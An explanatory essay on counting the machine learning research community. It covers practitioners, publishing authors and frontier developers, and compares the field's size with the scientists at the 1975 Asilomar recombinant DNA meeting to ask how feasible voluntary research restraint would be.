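# How large the machine learning research community is, how it is layered, and whose restraint matters

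## Why does the size of a research field matter for restraint, and who counts as a member?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples rather than follow rules written by a programmer. Researchers in the field design models and training methods, collect data, measure what trained systems can do, and adapt them to fields such as medicine. Some of this work could do harm, and people worried about that have asked whether researchers might hold back from the most dangerous parts. Whether they could depends partly on how many would have to agree. Headcounts of the field range from under a thousand to well over a million because they cover different groups.

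### Training, computing power and open weights

Most current AI models are neural networks, very large webs of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and a model's abilities lie in its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers set them. In pre-training, they feed the network enormous amounts of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, they then refine the resulting base model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but refining an existing one can cost very little. Some researchers have done it with as few as 1,000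 examples generated by a stronger model.

The usual yardstick for a training run is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Developers often do not publish the figure, so outsiders work it out. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research organization that tracks AI development, sets out two main ways to do so. One starts from the hardware. OpenAI's ImageGPT took about 2,500 days of work by a single V100, an older Nvidia chip that can perform at most 125 trillion operations a second. Real runs fall well short of the maximum, so Epoch AI assumes 30% of it:

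2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25×10^14 operations per second × 0.3 ≈ 8.1×10^21 FLOP

The other way is to count the operations from the model's design. Each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the network processes an example, and working out the corrections costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per weight per example, so for a language model training compute is about 6 × the number of weights × the number of examples × the number of passes through the data. (An example here is a token, a short piece of text.)

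Epoch AI uses such methods to estimate that the 2017 model that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current systems, took about 7×10^18 FLOP to train. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took approximately 5×10^26 FLOP, about seventy million times as much. Epoch AI's best-supported estimates may be off by a factor of three either way, and its most speculative ones by a factor of about thirty.

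FLOP measures the amount of computation done. The H100-equivalent is a common unit of computing capacity, named after the Nvidia chip that developers used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The ratio is based on chip specifications, and relative speeds in actual use can differ. World capacity had reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from the university's institute for human-centered AI.

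A developer can keep a finished model's weights on its own machines and sell access, or it can release an open-weight model, whose weights others can download and run. Smaller companies and university groups benefit greatly from these releases. But the developer cannot take the weights back, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody monitors them.

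### Restraint, and the Asilomar precedent

Restraint here means a decision not to do or publish research, or not to release a model, because of the harm it might cause. The definition covers a laboratory that cancels an experiment, an author who leaves a method out of a paper and a company that keeps its model weights private. It also covers temporary pauses, so it is broader than the definition in Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), which counts only indefinite decisions not to develop a technology, or at least not to deploy it. It is narrower about motive, because it requires a concern about harm. Maas lists many abandoned technologies, including nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and finds that cost, infighting or doubts about feasibility often ended such projects. He sees real concern about risk, treaty commitments, standing or public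 pressure in only a few cases.

The best-known case of scientists restraining themselves comes from molecular biology. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, making recombinant DNA. Some feared that a common gut bacterium might end up with genes from a tumor virus. In April 1974, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg met six colleagues to discuss the danger, and that July the group asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment until an international meeting could assess the risks. The first type could spread antibiotic resistance or toxin production to new bacterial strains, and the second joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), Katja Grace's case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that compliance was universal, even though nobody enforced the request and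 some scientists objected to it.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports about 150 molecular biologists and 16 invited members of the press, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives similar numbers. The organizers, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, counted 155 people in their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*: 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media. Their figure is preferable because they attached a list of names and affiliations. It leaves 134 participants outside the press, presumably including the handful of lawyers who spoke. On the last morning, the participants voted by show of hands to let most of the research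 resume under safeguards. Fredrickson reports four or five votes against.

Restraint seems easier in a small field, where people know who the others are, can reach them all and will probably hear about it if someone cheats. A large field also has more chances to fail. Suppose that one defector can defeat a limit, and that each group has a 99% chance of complying, whatever the others do. Ten groups will then all comply about 90% of the time (0.99^10). With 150 groups the chance is 22%, and with a thousand it is about one in 23,000. Real groups watch one another, so these figures are too pessimistic for a close-knit profession. But peer pressure can also discourage dissent. Grace relays a complaint, based on the recollections of two pioneers of the technique, that some scientists at Asilomar were afraid to vote as they believed.

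There is little historical evidence that size made the difference. Grace lists eleven factors that participants and observers thought important, but for the size of the field she cites only the astronomer Martin Rees. He wrote in 2003 that a voluntary consensus would be much harder to reach by then, because the community was far larger and commercial pressure had sharpened competition. A single case cannot separate those two causes. The effect of commercial pressure is also not simple, since Berg recalled that companies followed the later safety guidelines more strictly than almost any university did. Funding also helped secure compliance, because the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, could withhold support from anyone who ignored the guidelines, as the National Library of Medicine notes. The threat of losing funding cannot explain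 the earlier moratorium, which nobody enforced.

The Asilomar meeting included only some molecular biologists. The discipline had laboratories across the United States and Europe, and Berg and colleagues invited people who were doing or considering recombinant DNA work, along with experts on its hazards. The meeting could be small because few people could yet do the experiments. That was already changing, and according to Grace, leading scientists grew much more worried once less skilled colleagues could use the technique.

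### A large field with a small top

Machine learning is far larger than the group Berg had to persuade. A limit has to bind the people or organizations that could otherwise do what it forbids. In machine learning, their number varies enormously from one act to another, so the field's total size may be the wrong number to look at.

Only a few companies can pre-train a leading model. Industry also produces almost all models in the wider category of "notable" models, which Epoch AI picks by hand for their performance, historical importance or citations. Stanford HAI, using Epoch AI's list, counts 95 notable models in 2025, of which companies alone produced 87 and universities alone produced one. By contrast, a paper on a new training method may need only a few researchers and a modest number of chips, and a great many people could retrain an open-weight model for their own purposes. A few boards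 of directors could therefore agree to limit the largest training runs, but a limit on altering a released model would need the consent of everyone who has a copy.

The large group can also become able to do things that only the small group could do before. This happens at once when a developer releases a model's weights. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, has the same effect more gradually, and it works even when the stronger model's weights are private.

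A small number of researchers does not by itself make agreement likely. Maas observes that past restraint came more easily where a technology took a long time to develop and produced nothing profitable along the way, where one institution controlled the work, or where the public disliked the technology. He judges these features weak or absent in AI.

### Four layers

It helps to divide the field into four layers.

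| Layer | Who belongs to it | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioners | People whose job is to build, adapt or deploy machine learning systems, whether or not they publish | Person |
| Publishing researchers | Authors of at least one machine learning paper or preprint in a given period | Person |
| Large-scale developers | Organizations that have trained a model above a stated compute threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP, but are not at the leading edge | Organization |
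| Frontier developers | The few organizations whose models are at or close to the leading edge of general capability | Organization |

The four layers cannot be added up to a total, because two consist of people and two of organizations, and because they overlap. An engineer at a frontier developer is a practitioner, and is also a publishing researcher in any year she publishes a paper. A doctoral student with one workshop paper is a publishing researcher but may never have had a job in the field.

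Developers above a fixed compute threshold are not always at the frontier, because the threshold stays the same while the largest training runs grow. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP that was the largest of its day would be a fiftieth the size of the largest about two and a half years later. A company that trained one such model and then stopped would still be above the threshold but far behind the frontier.

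An employer can be prominent in one layer and missing from another, as the Chinese company Alibaba is. It ranks third in Stanford HAI's count of notable models for 2025, with 11, behind OpenAI with 19 and Google with 12. The same chapter includes a headcount of AI authors and inventors, with 220,520 in the United States alone. The headcount comes from Zeki, a data company that identifies talent outside China by visible output such as research and new models. An Alibaba engineer working in China is therefore not counted, however much she contributed to the 11 models. Dividing each country's models by its headcount would give a meaningless measure of researcher productivity for China.

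### Three choices behind every count

Zeki's gap is in coverage. Even a count with perfect coverage depends on which activity qualifies, the period it spans, and its unit.

Which country ranks first can depend on the activity measured. China publishes the most AI research, while the United States leads in notable models, with 50 to China's 30 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Similar-sounding definitions can also identify different organizations. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates the computing power a developer uses from what it owns, since some developers train on rented chips. A list of owners would put that rented capacity under the chips' owner instead of the developer.

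A count over a longer period includes people and organizations that have since stopped or slowed down. Meta ranks second to Google in notable models produced from 2014 to 2025, but in 2025 it produced only three, fewer than DeepSeek or South Korea's LG. The effect is stronger for people, because a student who publishes once and leaves is still included in a ten-year count of authors but not in the next year's count.

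The field can be measured in people, papers, organizations or models, and a count in one unit seldom converts reliably into another. A paper can have one author or several hundred. Stanford HAI assigns a model to every country where one of its authors works, so the national totals count an international team's model more than once. For restraint, the right unit is whoever makes the decision. Individual authors can usually decide whether to post a paper, so it makes sense to count people when considering a limit on publishing. A company decides whether to start a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so counting its thousands of employees would greatly overstate how many parties have to agree.

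## How many people do machine learning research?

A headcount depends more on how the group is defined than on anything else. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has counted American AI workers under two definitions. The older one includes everyone in occupations selected from a standard list, whether or not they work with AI. Using that definition, CSET's *US AI Workforce Brief* counted 14 million people in 2018, about 9% of US employment. The newer definition includes only roles that contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems. With it, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, estimate that the United States had about 519,000 AI workers in March 2026. Under the older definition, they count nearly 28 million in the current workforce, about 54 times as many.

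### Counting jobs and professional profiles

The same CSET report's headline figure is about 1.6 million US job postings for AI development roles between January 2010 and February 2026, out of about 485 million postings of all kinds. There were 331,445 such postings in 2025 alone. Postings are not a count of workers, since an employer may post a similar job every year and one person may hold several of the jobs over sixteen years.

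To find them, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. Experts first labeled 1,023 postings by hand, judging whether each job required specialist AI skills and whether it contributed directly to building an AI system. A job that clearly met the second criterion qualified even if it didn't meet the first, so a project manager without specialist skills could be included. The team then wrote more than 60 labeling rules, some keyword searches and others prompts for a language model, and used these rules to label 50,000 postings as training data.

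The scores they report imply that, in a test on 108 postings, the classifier caught 43 of the 45 AI development jobs and wrongly flagged seven of the other 63. That is a good result, but the test set had a much higher share of AI jobs than the full dataset, where only about one posting in 300 is for AI development. Most of the others, such as those for nurses or truck drivers, should be easy to reject. Still, a test on 108 postings cannot rule out that the classifier wrongly accepts one ordinary posting in a thousand, which would add some 480,000 false ones, or 30% of the 1.6 million.

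The step from postings to people needs a further assumption:

AI workers = the sum, over all occupations, of (AI share of the occupation's postings × people employed in the occupation)

About 52% of postings for data scientists were for AI development, so the method counts 52 of every 100 employed data scientists toward the total. The share was 94% for machine learning engineers. The method assumes that existing jobs resemble advertised ones, and Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly for AI roles. I expect growth to bias the estimate upward, since a new kind of work usually makes up a larger share of vacancies than of existing jobs.

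*Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the European think tank Interface, has the widest count of practitioners, covering about 1.6 million people in 84 countries as of September 2025. The match with CSET's number of postings is a coincidence. The data come from Revelio Labs, which gathers public professional profiles, and Interface used a language model to sort the profiles into three tiers. People in the top tier develop, apply or research deep learning, the family of methods that uses large neural networks. The middle tier contains software and data professionals, who may use simple machine learning techniques. People in the bottom tier have non-technical jobs in the AI industry, or are interested in AI but work in another field.

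The summary of the Interface study describes all 1.6 million people as technical professionals, but according to its methods section, the count includes the bottom tier, which Interface defines as non-technical. Germany, for example, has over 17,000 people in the top tier, more than 75,000 in the middle and nearly 25,000 at the bottom, so about a fifth of its AI professionals are not technical by that definition.

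The German figures also allow a rough guess at the number of deep learning specialists outside China. About 15% of Germany's total are in the top tier. Interface's *Technical Tiers* (2025) ranks Germany sixth among 31 countries on this share, ahead of the United States, and India last. The United States and India have the largest AI workforces in the data, so the overall share is probably below Germany's. That would mean fewer than about 230,000 specialists.

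The sorting is noisy, as the language model agreed with human judges on 80 of 100 test profiles. Interface argues that totals are more reliable than individual classifications. That holds if the mistakes cancel out, but they may not for a small tier. In an invented example, 150 of 1,000 people are specialists. If the model correctly labels 120 of them but also mislabels a tenth of the other 850 as specialists, it would count 205 specialists, 37% too many.

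### Counting authors and inventors

Other counts are based on what people have produced. One is Zeki's headcount of AI authors and inventors in the *AI Index Report 2026*, which includes 220,520 people in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The 21 countries in the chart add up to about 523,000, but the appendix lists the same 21 countries and gives Zeki's total outside China as 658,000. Stanford HAI does not explain the gap. Perhaps Zeki could not assign the other 135,000 people to a country for 2025.

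Stanford HAI calls these people "top" talent, but the standard cannot be very high, because about one in 900 Swiss residents meets it. Healthcare and bioinformatics is among the most common specialties, alongside computer vision and software engineering. The total also includes some people who have left the field, because Zeki assumes that people still hold their latest job if their profile gives no end date. This allows for late updates, but somebody who left the field in 2019 and never edited their profile would still be counted in the 2025 figure.

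The count for a single country depends on the definition used. Zeki's count of 48,520 for Germany is nearly three times Interface's top tier there and about half of its top two tiers combined. The difference is larger in India, where Interface finds over 207,000 AI professionals in Bengaluru alone, four times the number of authors and inventors that Zeki finds in the whole country.

Degrees are a poor substitute for either kind of count. According to the Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report*, in 2022 American universities awarded 205 doctorates labeled "artificial intelligence" and 1,484 labeled "computer science". About 42% of the Americans Zeki counts, or 93,000 people, hold a doctorate. Those two fields would need 55 years to produce that many at the 2022 rate, so most of these people must have trained in other fields or abroad. Some researchers have no degree at all, and the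 Council notes that OpenAI has hired a few straight out of high school.

Researchers who publish can be counted from their papers. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) found no ready list of AI researchers to survey, so they built one from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They extracted 165,226 distinct authors from 43,325 papers posted in four AI-related categories between January 2020 and February 2024. They emailed a random 99,516 of these authors, and about 7.6% started the survey.

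Their list is probably far from complete. A different database, Dimensions, records 60,000 AI publications in 2024 alone. The list is also broad, since it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Three-quarters of the respondents said that their job mostly involved AI, and 20% said it somewhat did. The answers cannot show where researchers live. The survey was in English, and only 8% of those who named a country worked in China, which publishes more AI research than any other country.

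A narrower count covers only researchers who wrote influential papers. *Meet some of the Chinese AI scientists*, by Peng, describes a study in which a UN industrial development office in China and the Shenzhen company Dongbi Data examined nearly 200,000 researchers and about 100,000 high-impact papers. The study covers 2015 to 2024, according to Asia Business Daily. Ten years of high-impact papers yielded only slightly more people than four years of a broader but incomplete set.

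### The gap over China

China is missing from Zeki's data and from Interface's 84 countries. The best recent figure for China is 30,000 active AI researchers, from an analysis of Dimensions data up to 2024. Ellis (2025) summarizes the analysis in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, written for Digital Science, which owns Dimensions. Ellis does not define "active" and mentions China's large student and postdoctoral population separately, so the figure may leave out many junior authors.

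The analysis that counts 30,000 active researchers in China uses a much stricter measure than Zeki, which counts 220,520 in the United States, so the two figures can't be used to compare the countries. The same analysis found that China published as many AI papers in 2024 as the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union combined, and that China's pool of researchers is far larger than those of its rivals. By that measure, the United States must have well under 30,000 active researchers, less than a seventh of Zeki's count.

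Interface cites outside research that puts the technology workforce of cities such as Beijing and Shanghai above 500,000. That figure includes all kinds of technology workers, so it cannot fill the gap in the AI count either.

### Authors at the leading venues

Surveys of experts usually draw on a far smaller population. For AI, the sampling frame (the list of people who could be invited) has often been the authors at a few prestigious conferences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS, two of the leading machine learning conferences.

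AI Impacts, a research group that surveys experts about the future of AI, drew on the same two conferences for its 2022 survey and got 738 responses. In October 2023 it expanded the survey to five conferences and a journal. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published in one of the six venues in the previous year. The number of respondents nearly quadrupled, largely because the survey covered more venues.

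If between 8% and 20% of the people invited took part, the invitations went to roughly 14,000 to 35,000 authors. O'Donovan and colleagues achieved a response rate of about 8%, and 20% allows for a more successful survey. At either rate, authors at the leading venues number in the tens of thousands, a small part of everyone who publishes on machine learning.

### The main counts side by side

| Source | Group counted | Method | Coverage | Date | Result |
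|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Workers in AI-related occupations, broadly defined | Census data by occupation | United States | 2018 | 14 million |
| Interface | AI professionals, including some in non-technical jobs | Public profiles, sorted by a language model | 84 countries, without China | September 2025 | 1.6 million |
| Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita | People in AI development jobs | AI share of postings × employment | United States | March 2026 | 519,000 |
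| Stanford HAI | AI authors and inventors | Research, data and models, plus career histories | 21 countries, without China | 2025 | About 523,000 (sum) |
| Peng | Authors of high-impact AI papers | Papers and citations | World | 2015–2024 | Nearly 200,000 |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Authors in four arXiv categories | Names on 43,325 papers | World | January 2020–February 2024 | 165,226 |
| Ellis | "Active" AI researchers | Publication database | China | Up to 2024 | 30,000 |
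| Grace and colleagues | Recent authors at six leading venues | Survey responses | World | October 2023 | 2,778 respondents |

Two estimates from 2017 still circulate, though neither is a good guide to the field's size today. The Tencent Research Institute, part of the Chinese internet company, put the world's AI "researchers and practitioners" at 300,000, about two-thirds of them in industry and the rest at universities. The Canadian start-up Element AI estimated that fewer than 10,000 people had the skills for serious AI research. Both could have been roughly right, because Tencent included practitioners and students as well as researchers, while Element AI was trying to count only elite researchers. Element AI later counted about 22,400 people who had published at 21 leading conferences in 2018.

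### Where the errors come from

Even with an agreed definition, it is hard to count the people behind a list of names. Computer scientists call this task name disambiguation. A program may count one person twice if she publishes as both "J. Smith" and "Jane Smith", or merge two people who are both called Wei Zhang. Merging is a particular danger with Chinese names, because many that differ in Chinese characters are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet.

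The two errors can cancel each other out in the total. In a hypothetical population of 100,000 authors, if 10,000 appear under two spellings, the count rises by 10,000. If another 20,000 form pairs who share a name, it falls by 10,000. The total is then correct, but the records of 30,000 people are wrong, so any figure for how often individuals publish, or whether they return the next year, will be unreliable. Permanent identifiers such as ORCID, a number that a researcher can attach to every paper, would solve the problem if everyone used them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists one for eight of its nine authors.

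One-time authors inflate counts taken over several years, even when every name is correct. For example, if a field has 50,000 authors who publish every year, and another 100,000 each year who publish once and never again, a one-year count gives 150,000 people and a four-year count gives 450,000, although the field has not grown. Counts over several years, like the one by O'Donovan and colleagues, are therefore a poor measure of how many people are publishing at any one time.

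Job titles also don't show how much of a person's work is machine learning. Interface gives the example of two software engineers with the same title, one of whom spends 80% of her time on machine learning while the other does only conventional programming. Reading the duties in a job posting helps. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, for instance, excluded a posting for a machine learning engineer whose main task was to build mapping software. But many workers do some of both, and a yes-or-no classification has to either count them or leave them out.

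The line between using machine learning and researching it is just as unclear. A biologist who trains a standard model on images of cells and publishes the result may be counted as an AI author, though she has added nothing to the methods. An engineer who finds a better way to train models may never publish and so never be counted, even though the engineer's restraint may matter more. Companies have grown more secretive about such work. Stanford HAI reports that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Counts of authors are therefore likely to be least complete for the companies that build the most capable systems. By some claims, fewer than 1,000 people at these companies have the skills to build a frontier model.

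### Estimating the people missing from a list

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the size of animal populations they cannot count directly. They catch some fish in a lake, for example, mark them and put them back. Later they make a second catch and check what fraction of the fish are marked. If a fifth are, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the lake's fish.

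Two lists of authors can play the part of the two catches. Let n1 be the number of people on the first list, n2 the number on the second, m the number on both, and N the unknown total. If being on one list makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other, the share of the second list that also appears on the first should match the first list's share of the population:

m / n2 ≈ n1 / N, which gives N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

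As an invented example, suppose one venue has 20,000 authors and another has 30,000, with 6,000 in common. The estimated total is 20,000 × 30,000 / 6,000 = 100,000. The two author lists contain 44,000 different people, so the estimate implies that another 56,000 appear on neither.

The assumption of independence fails because some authors publish far more than others, and a prolific author is likely to be on both lists. Suppose that the true population is 100,000, and that 20,000 of these people are prolific, with a 60% chance of appearing at the first venue and a 70% chance at the second. The other 80,000 have chances of 10% and 20%. The venues still have 20,000 and 30,000 authors, but the expected overlap is now 10,000, of whom 8,400 are prolific. The formula therefore gives 60,000, which is two-fifths below the true population.

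Specialization, by contrast, raises the estimate. Researchers who work on images tend to publish at different conferences from those who work on language, so two such conferences will share few authors. If specialization cut the number of shared authors from 6,000 to 2,000, the same formula would give 300,000 instead of 100,000. Failed name matching also raises the estimate. If a program missed 1,000 of the 6,000 shared authors, the estimate would rise from 100,000 to 120,000.

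Statisticians can model some of these patterns with three or more lists, but they still cannot detect people who have no chance of appearing on any list, such as an engineer whose employer forbids publication. The method also assumes that the population stays the same between catches, but machine learning gains and loses authors all the time. It is most useful for estimating how many authors a set of publication lists has missed, and is of little use for counting practitioners.

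### Defensible ranges

Two rough calculations give similar totals for practitioners outside China. If Germany's split between tiers is typical, about 79% of Interface's 1.6 million people, or 1.26 million, are technical. The second calculation starts from CSET's 519,000 American workers. The United States has 42% of the authors and inventors in Zeki's 21 countries, and if it has the same share of practitioners, those countries have about 1.23 million in total. The close agreement is partly luck, because Interface covers many more countries than Zeki and neither assumption is secure.

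That figure excludes China, and none of these sources gives a comparable number for it. If China has between 25% and 100% as many practitioners as the rest of the world, the total is roughly 1.5 to 2.5 million. Allowing for classification errors and people without online profiles, a range of one to three million is defensible. Counting whole occupations gives tens of millions, but most of those people do not build AI systems.

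The range for publishing researchers depends on the period counted, and a single year is the most useful. In 2025, arXiv had 308,583 active authors of computer science papers. If at least half of them worked on machine learning, the minimum is about 150,000. Adding people who publish only in journals or conference proceedings, or who post their machine learning work in other sections of arXiv, a reasonable upper limit is about 500,000. Zeki's total is only slightly higher. It leaves out China, but it has accumulated over fifteen years and includes people who contributed data or models without writing a paper.

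A range of 150,000 to 500,000 is wide, but even its lower end is over a thousand times the number of scientists at Asilomar. A limit on publishing that needed every author's consent would require all of these people to agree. If the leading venues enforced a limit through their own rules, it would apply directly to tens of thousands of authors, and the rest could still post their papers elsewhere.

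## How fast are submissions growing, and does that mean more researchers?

The range of 150,000 to 500,000 publishing researchers is for 2025, and it will soon be out of date if the field is growing as fast as conference submissions. In the latest round, submissions rose by 68% at one leading machine learning conference and doubled at another. But submissions can also rise without any new researchers, when the same people write more papers or send one paper to several conferences in turn.

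### What the conferences report

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences rather than in journals. Authors submit full papers by a deadline, reviewers assess them, and more experienced researchers called area chairs weigh the reviews. The leading conferences include NeurIPS, ICML and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) puts submissions to the main track at 9,467 in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. The average growth rate and the doubling time follow from those two numbers:

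(21,575 / 9,467)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 0.179, or about 18% a year

ln 2 / ln 1.179 ≈ 4.2 years

NeurIPS submissions grew by about 13% a year up to 2024 and by 38% in the year after, so the average understates the latest growth. These rates use a 2024 count of 15,671 submissions from Gan and Gan (2026), who collected conference records for *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, a study of how organizations check work.

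ICLR has grown faster. It had 7,262 submissions in 2024 and 11,603 in 2025, and ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026) gives 19,525 for 2026. Submissions therefore rose by 60% and then 68%, doubling about every 17 months. ICML received 12,107 submissions in 2025, and ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives 24,661 for 2026, slightly more than twice as many. The official NeurIPS series stops at 2025, and the October newsletter from NeurIPS (2026) gives no total for the main track.

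| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Reviewers | Attendance, including virtual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 9,467 | – | – | 22,823 (all virtual) |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 15,671 | about 4,500 | 13,640 | 19,756 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 20,518 | about 26,382 |
| ICLR 2024 | 7,262 | – | 8,950 | 6,533 |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 3,704 | 18,325 | 11,137 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,357 | 21,674 | 9,954 |
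| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | – | – | over 8,000 |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | – | 22,789 |

The attendance column is the least useful guide to the size of the field. The fact sheet from NeurIPS (2025) shows 1,354 people in 2010, 13,000 in 2019 and 22,823 in 2020, when the conference moved online. Attendance doubled from 2019 to 2025, but it rose only 16% from 2020 to 2025, a period in which submissions more than doubled. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2025) notes that virtual conferences draw larger crowds and that their attendance is harder to measure.

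Attendance also depends on location and room capacity. ICLR drew 3,758 people in Kigali in 2023 and 6,533 in Vienna a year later. In 2026 its attendance fell by 11% while submissions rose by 68%. ICML's in-person places sold out for the first time in 2026, so an unknown number of people who wanted to go could not. NeurIPS (2026) has divided its December meeting between Sydney, Atlanta and Paris and allocates registrations among the three sites. Many attendees have not written a paper, since entrepreneurs, engineers and students also come.

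The number of reviewers depends on a conference's rules. ICLR's reviewer roster more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, but Gan and Gan point out that 2025 was the first year ICLR required authors to review in return. The requirement did not cover area chairs, whose number grew by only 32%, so each had more papers to handle. People on the roster also do not always write reviews. ICLR lists 21,674 reviewers for 2026, but according to its retrospective (ICLR, 2026), 18,054 people wrote the 76,139 reviews, a little over four each.

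### One paper, several submissions

Acceptances mostly follow submissions, so they are not a much firmer measure of how many researchers there are, even though a paper normally appears at only one conference. NeurIPS accepted 24.5% of its submissions in 2025, about the same share as in earlier years, and the chairs report that space in the venue played a negligible role. If a conference accepts a steady quarter of its submissions, acceptances double when submissions double, whether or not more people are writing papers.

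At ICLR 2026, authors withdrew 5,042 submissions, about a quarter of the total. The chairs rejected another 779 without a full review for breaking the rules, and 8,408 more at the end of the process. Many of these authors presumably revised their papers and submitted them elsewhere, which ICLR encourages.

The three most recent rounds with official figures (NeurIPS 2025, ICLR 2026 and ICML 2026) had 65,761 submissions in total. If no accepted paper was submitted again, these represent between 35,308 and 65,761 different papers. The lower figure is the sum of ICML's 24,661 submissions and the 10,647 papers that the other two conferences had already accepted.

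Resubmission can also increase the number of submissions when the amount of research isn't growing. If authors resubmitted every paper until a conference accepted it, each paper would need about 3.1 submissions on average at ICLR's 2025 acceptance rate of 32%, and about 3.6 at the 2026 rate of 27%. This drop in the acceptance rate would eventually raise the number of submissions by 16% without one additional paper. In practice the effect is smaller because authors give up on some papers, but it compounds, because more submissions lead to more rejections and some of the rejected papers are submitted again.

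### More authors, or more papers each?

*Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to separate growth in the number of researchers from growth in the number of papers. It covers computer science papers from 2010 to 2025, using arXiv preprints, submissions to ICLR, and DBLP, a database of formally published papers. The arXiv data include every paper with at least one of the site's 40 computer science labels, so the main results cover all of computer science and not only machine learning.

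Their method starts with fractional counting, which gives each of a paper's n authors credit for 1/n of the paper. Someone who writes one paper alone and another with three colleagues gets 1 + 1/4 = 1.25. Because every paper hands out exactly one unit of credit, the credit of all authors adds up to the number of papers. Dividing that sum by the number of active authors, meaning distinct people with at least one paper that year, gives the average credit. So the following is always true:

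papers = active authors × mean fractional output

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, which makes it possible to split growth into two parts:

growth in log papers = growth in log authors + growth in log mean output

Li and colleagues divide the authors of 2021 and 2025 into four groups.

| Group | Authors | Mean output, 2021 | Mean output, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active in both years | 68,081 | 0.699 | 0.988 |
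| Active in 2021 but not in 2025 | 87,539 | 0.342 | – |
| First arXiv computer science paper after 2021, active in 2025 | 203,928 | – | 0.328 |
| Older authors absent in 2021, back in 2025 | 36,574 | – | 0.493 |

The table lists 155,620 active authors in 2021 and 308,583 in 2025, a rise of 98%. Multiplying each count by that year's mean output gives about 77,500 papers in 2021 and 152,200 in 2025, a rise of 96%. Mean output barely changed, from 0.498 to 0.493 papers per author. In logarithms, papers grew by 0.675, with authors contributing 0.685 and mean output −0.010, so author growth accounts for slightly more than all the growth in papers.

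For 2022 to 2025, the years after the release of ChatGPT, Li and colleagues attribute 98.9% of the growth in the logarithm of the number of papers to the number of authors and 1.1% to output per author. With first-author counting, which credits each paper entirely to the person named first, the split is 91.1% to 8.9%.

The second calculation matters because fractional counting can make larger teams look like a larger field. In an invented example, 100 people write 50 papers in pairs. Some years later, the same 50 lead authors write two papers each, and every paper has four authors because the original 100 people have brought in 100 helpers. Papers and authors have both doubled, so mean fractional output is still 0.5 papers per author. All the growth therefore appears to come from new authors, even though the lead authors have doubled their output. Counting first authors instead gives 50 in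 both periods, so all the growth appears as higher output per lead author.

Teams have grown, from an average of 2.64 authors per arXiv computer science paper in 2010–2012 to 4.75 in 2023–2025. Over the same period, the average author's papers per year rose from 1.54 to 2.36. Because team size grew faster than papers per author, mean fractional output, which splits credit for each paper among its authors, fell by 15%. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, find a similar pattern at NeurIPS, where accepted papers increased about fiftyfold and authors per paper roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024.

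Counting only first authors attributes somewhat more of the growth to output per person than fractional counting does, but nine-tenths still comes from an increase in the number of people who lead papers. The two results would differ much more if team growth were the main explanation. This is good evidence that the growth up to 2025 did not come mainly from a fixed group writing faster.

The other sources also point to more researchers. Between the 2017 and 2025 editions of ICLR, submissions grew 23.9-fold and the number of distinct submitting authors grew 25-fold. In DBLP, the number of authors also grew faster than the number of papers. Mathematics and physics have grown more slowly than computer science, and differences in author growth explain 94% to 98% of the gap.

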